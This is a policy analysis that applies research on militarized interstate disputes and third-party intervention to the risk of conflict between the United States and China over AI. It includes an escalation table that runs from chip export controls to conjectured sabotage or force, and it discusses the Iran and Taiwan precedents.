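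The two leading AI powers have poor records with binding rulings. The United States withdrew from the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, during a case that Nicaragua brought and later won. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling in favour of the Philippines in their dispute over the South China Sea. The finding about courts is therefore more useful to middle powers writing an AI agreement among themselves than to the United States and China.

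Experience with rivers and fisheries may not influence AI talks much. In *Conflict management as an insular strategy?*, Owsiak and Mitchell report that pairs of states learn mostly within one issue. How two governments handled a past river dispute affects how they handle later river disputes more than how they handle disputes over land. Pairs of states also learn more from less demanding methods, such as negotiation, than from more demanding ones, such as courts. If AI follows this pattern, the first few uses of the US–China incident channel could shape later practice between the two countries more than decades of arms control do.

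### What carries over to AI

These data include no militarized disputes over AI governance. The figure of 0.09 for multiparty disputes over issues other than territory is the chance of war after a state has threatened, displayed or used force, not the chance that talks fail. Most failed talks leave states without a treaty but lead to nothing worse.

To forecast the risk of war over AI, one would have to multiply the 0.09 by the chance that a disagreement over AI becomes militarized. No data exist from which to estimate that chance, but if it were 2% a year, to pick a number purely for illustration, the risk of war would be about 0.18% a year, or one in 550. The 0.09 may not apply either, because much of the data behind it comes from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, before nuclear weapons made war between great powers so dangerous to those who start it.

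The data would also miss much of what states might do to each other over AI. A cyberattack on a data centre is not clearly a use of military force, and the attacker might never admit to it. A cut in chip supplies would not count. Economic measures make up only 6% of the interventions that Corbetta and Dixon recorded, but they have been the main form of pressure over AI.

The idea that outsiders enter a conflict in stages carries over best. Corbetta and Dixon describe third states moving from statements to economic measures and then to military ones, often stopping partway. Earlier research they cite found that each step makes war more likely and retreat harder, although states can skip steps. The table applies this sequence to AI.

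| Step | Status in December 2026 | What has happened, or might |
|---|---|---|
| A state restricts a rival's access to AI hardware | Has happened | The United States has controlled sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and extended the controls to overseas data centres in November 2026 |
| Its allies add restrictions of their own | Has happened | Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of chip-making equipment in 2023 |
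| The target retaliates economically | Has happened | China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023 |
| A state demands that a rival halt a particular AI project, and allies back the demand | Conjecture | The demand might follow a serious incident or evidence of a secret training run |
| A state sabotages a rival's AI programme | Conjecture; no publicly confirmed case | The attacker might damage data centres or corrupt a model during training |
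| A state threatens or uses force over AI, and allies join | Conjecture | The first explicit threat would open a militarized dispute |

The steps taken so far were disputes over trade and technological advantage, in which safety played little part. None involved military action, and the two governments later set up an incident channel. Allies have hesitated too. The Dutch, for example, objected to further export controls. Of the 314 pairs of states that Corbetta and Dixon examined, 138 had disputes in which no outsider took sides.

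Iran's nuclear programme shows that a policy dispute over a dangerous technology can escalate from sanctions to sabotage to military attack, even after an agreement. The United States and its European allies imposed sanctions on Iran. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Iran and six other countries reached an agreement in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Under Petersen and colleagues' counting rule, American entry on that date would not make the dispute multiparty, but earlier American threats of force might.

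China is a much harder target than Iran. It has nuclear weapons that can reach the United States, and it has too many data centres to destroy in one night. Both facts make an open attack over AI less likely, but covert sabotage remains tempting.

If the last steps in the table happened, existing alliances would probably matter more than the AI coalitions of 2026. Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation don't require members to defend anyone. But the United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and most of Europe, while China has one only with North Korea. Based on Vasquez and Rundlett's findings, these treaties could turn a war between two states into a larger one.

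An AI dispute might also come to involve territory. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own. If a crisis over computing power spread to control of the island, it would involve both a territorial claim and several armed parties, the combination that Petersen and colleagues found most likely to end in war.
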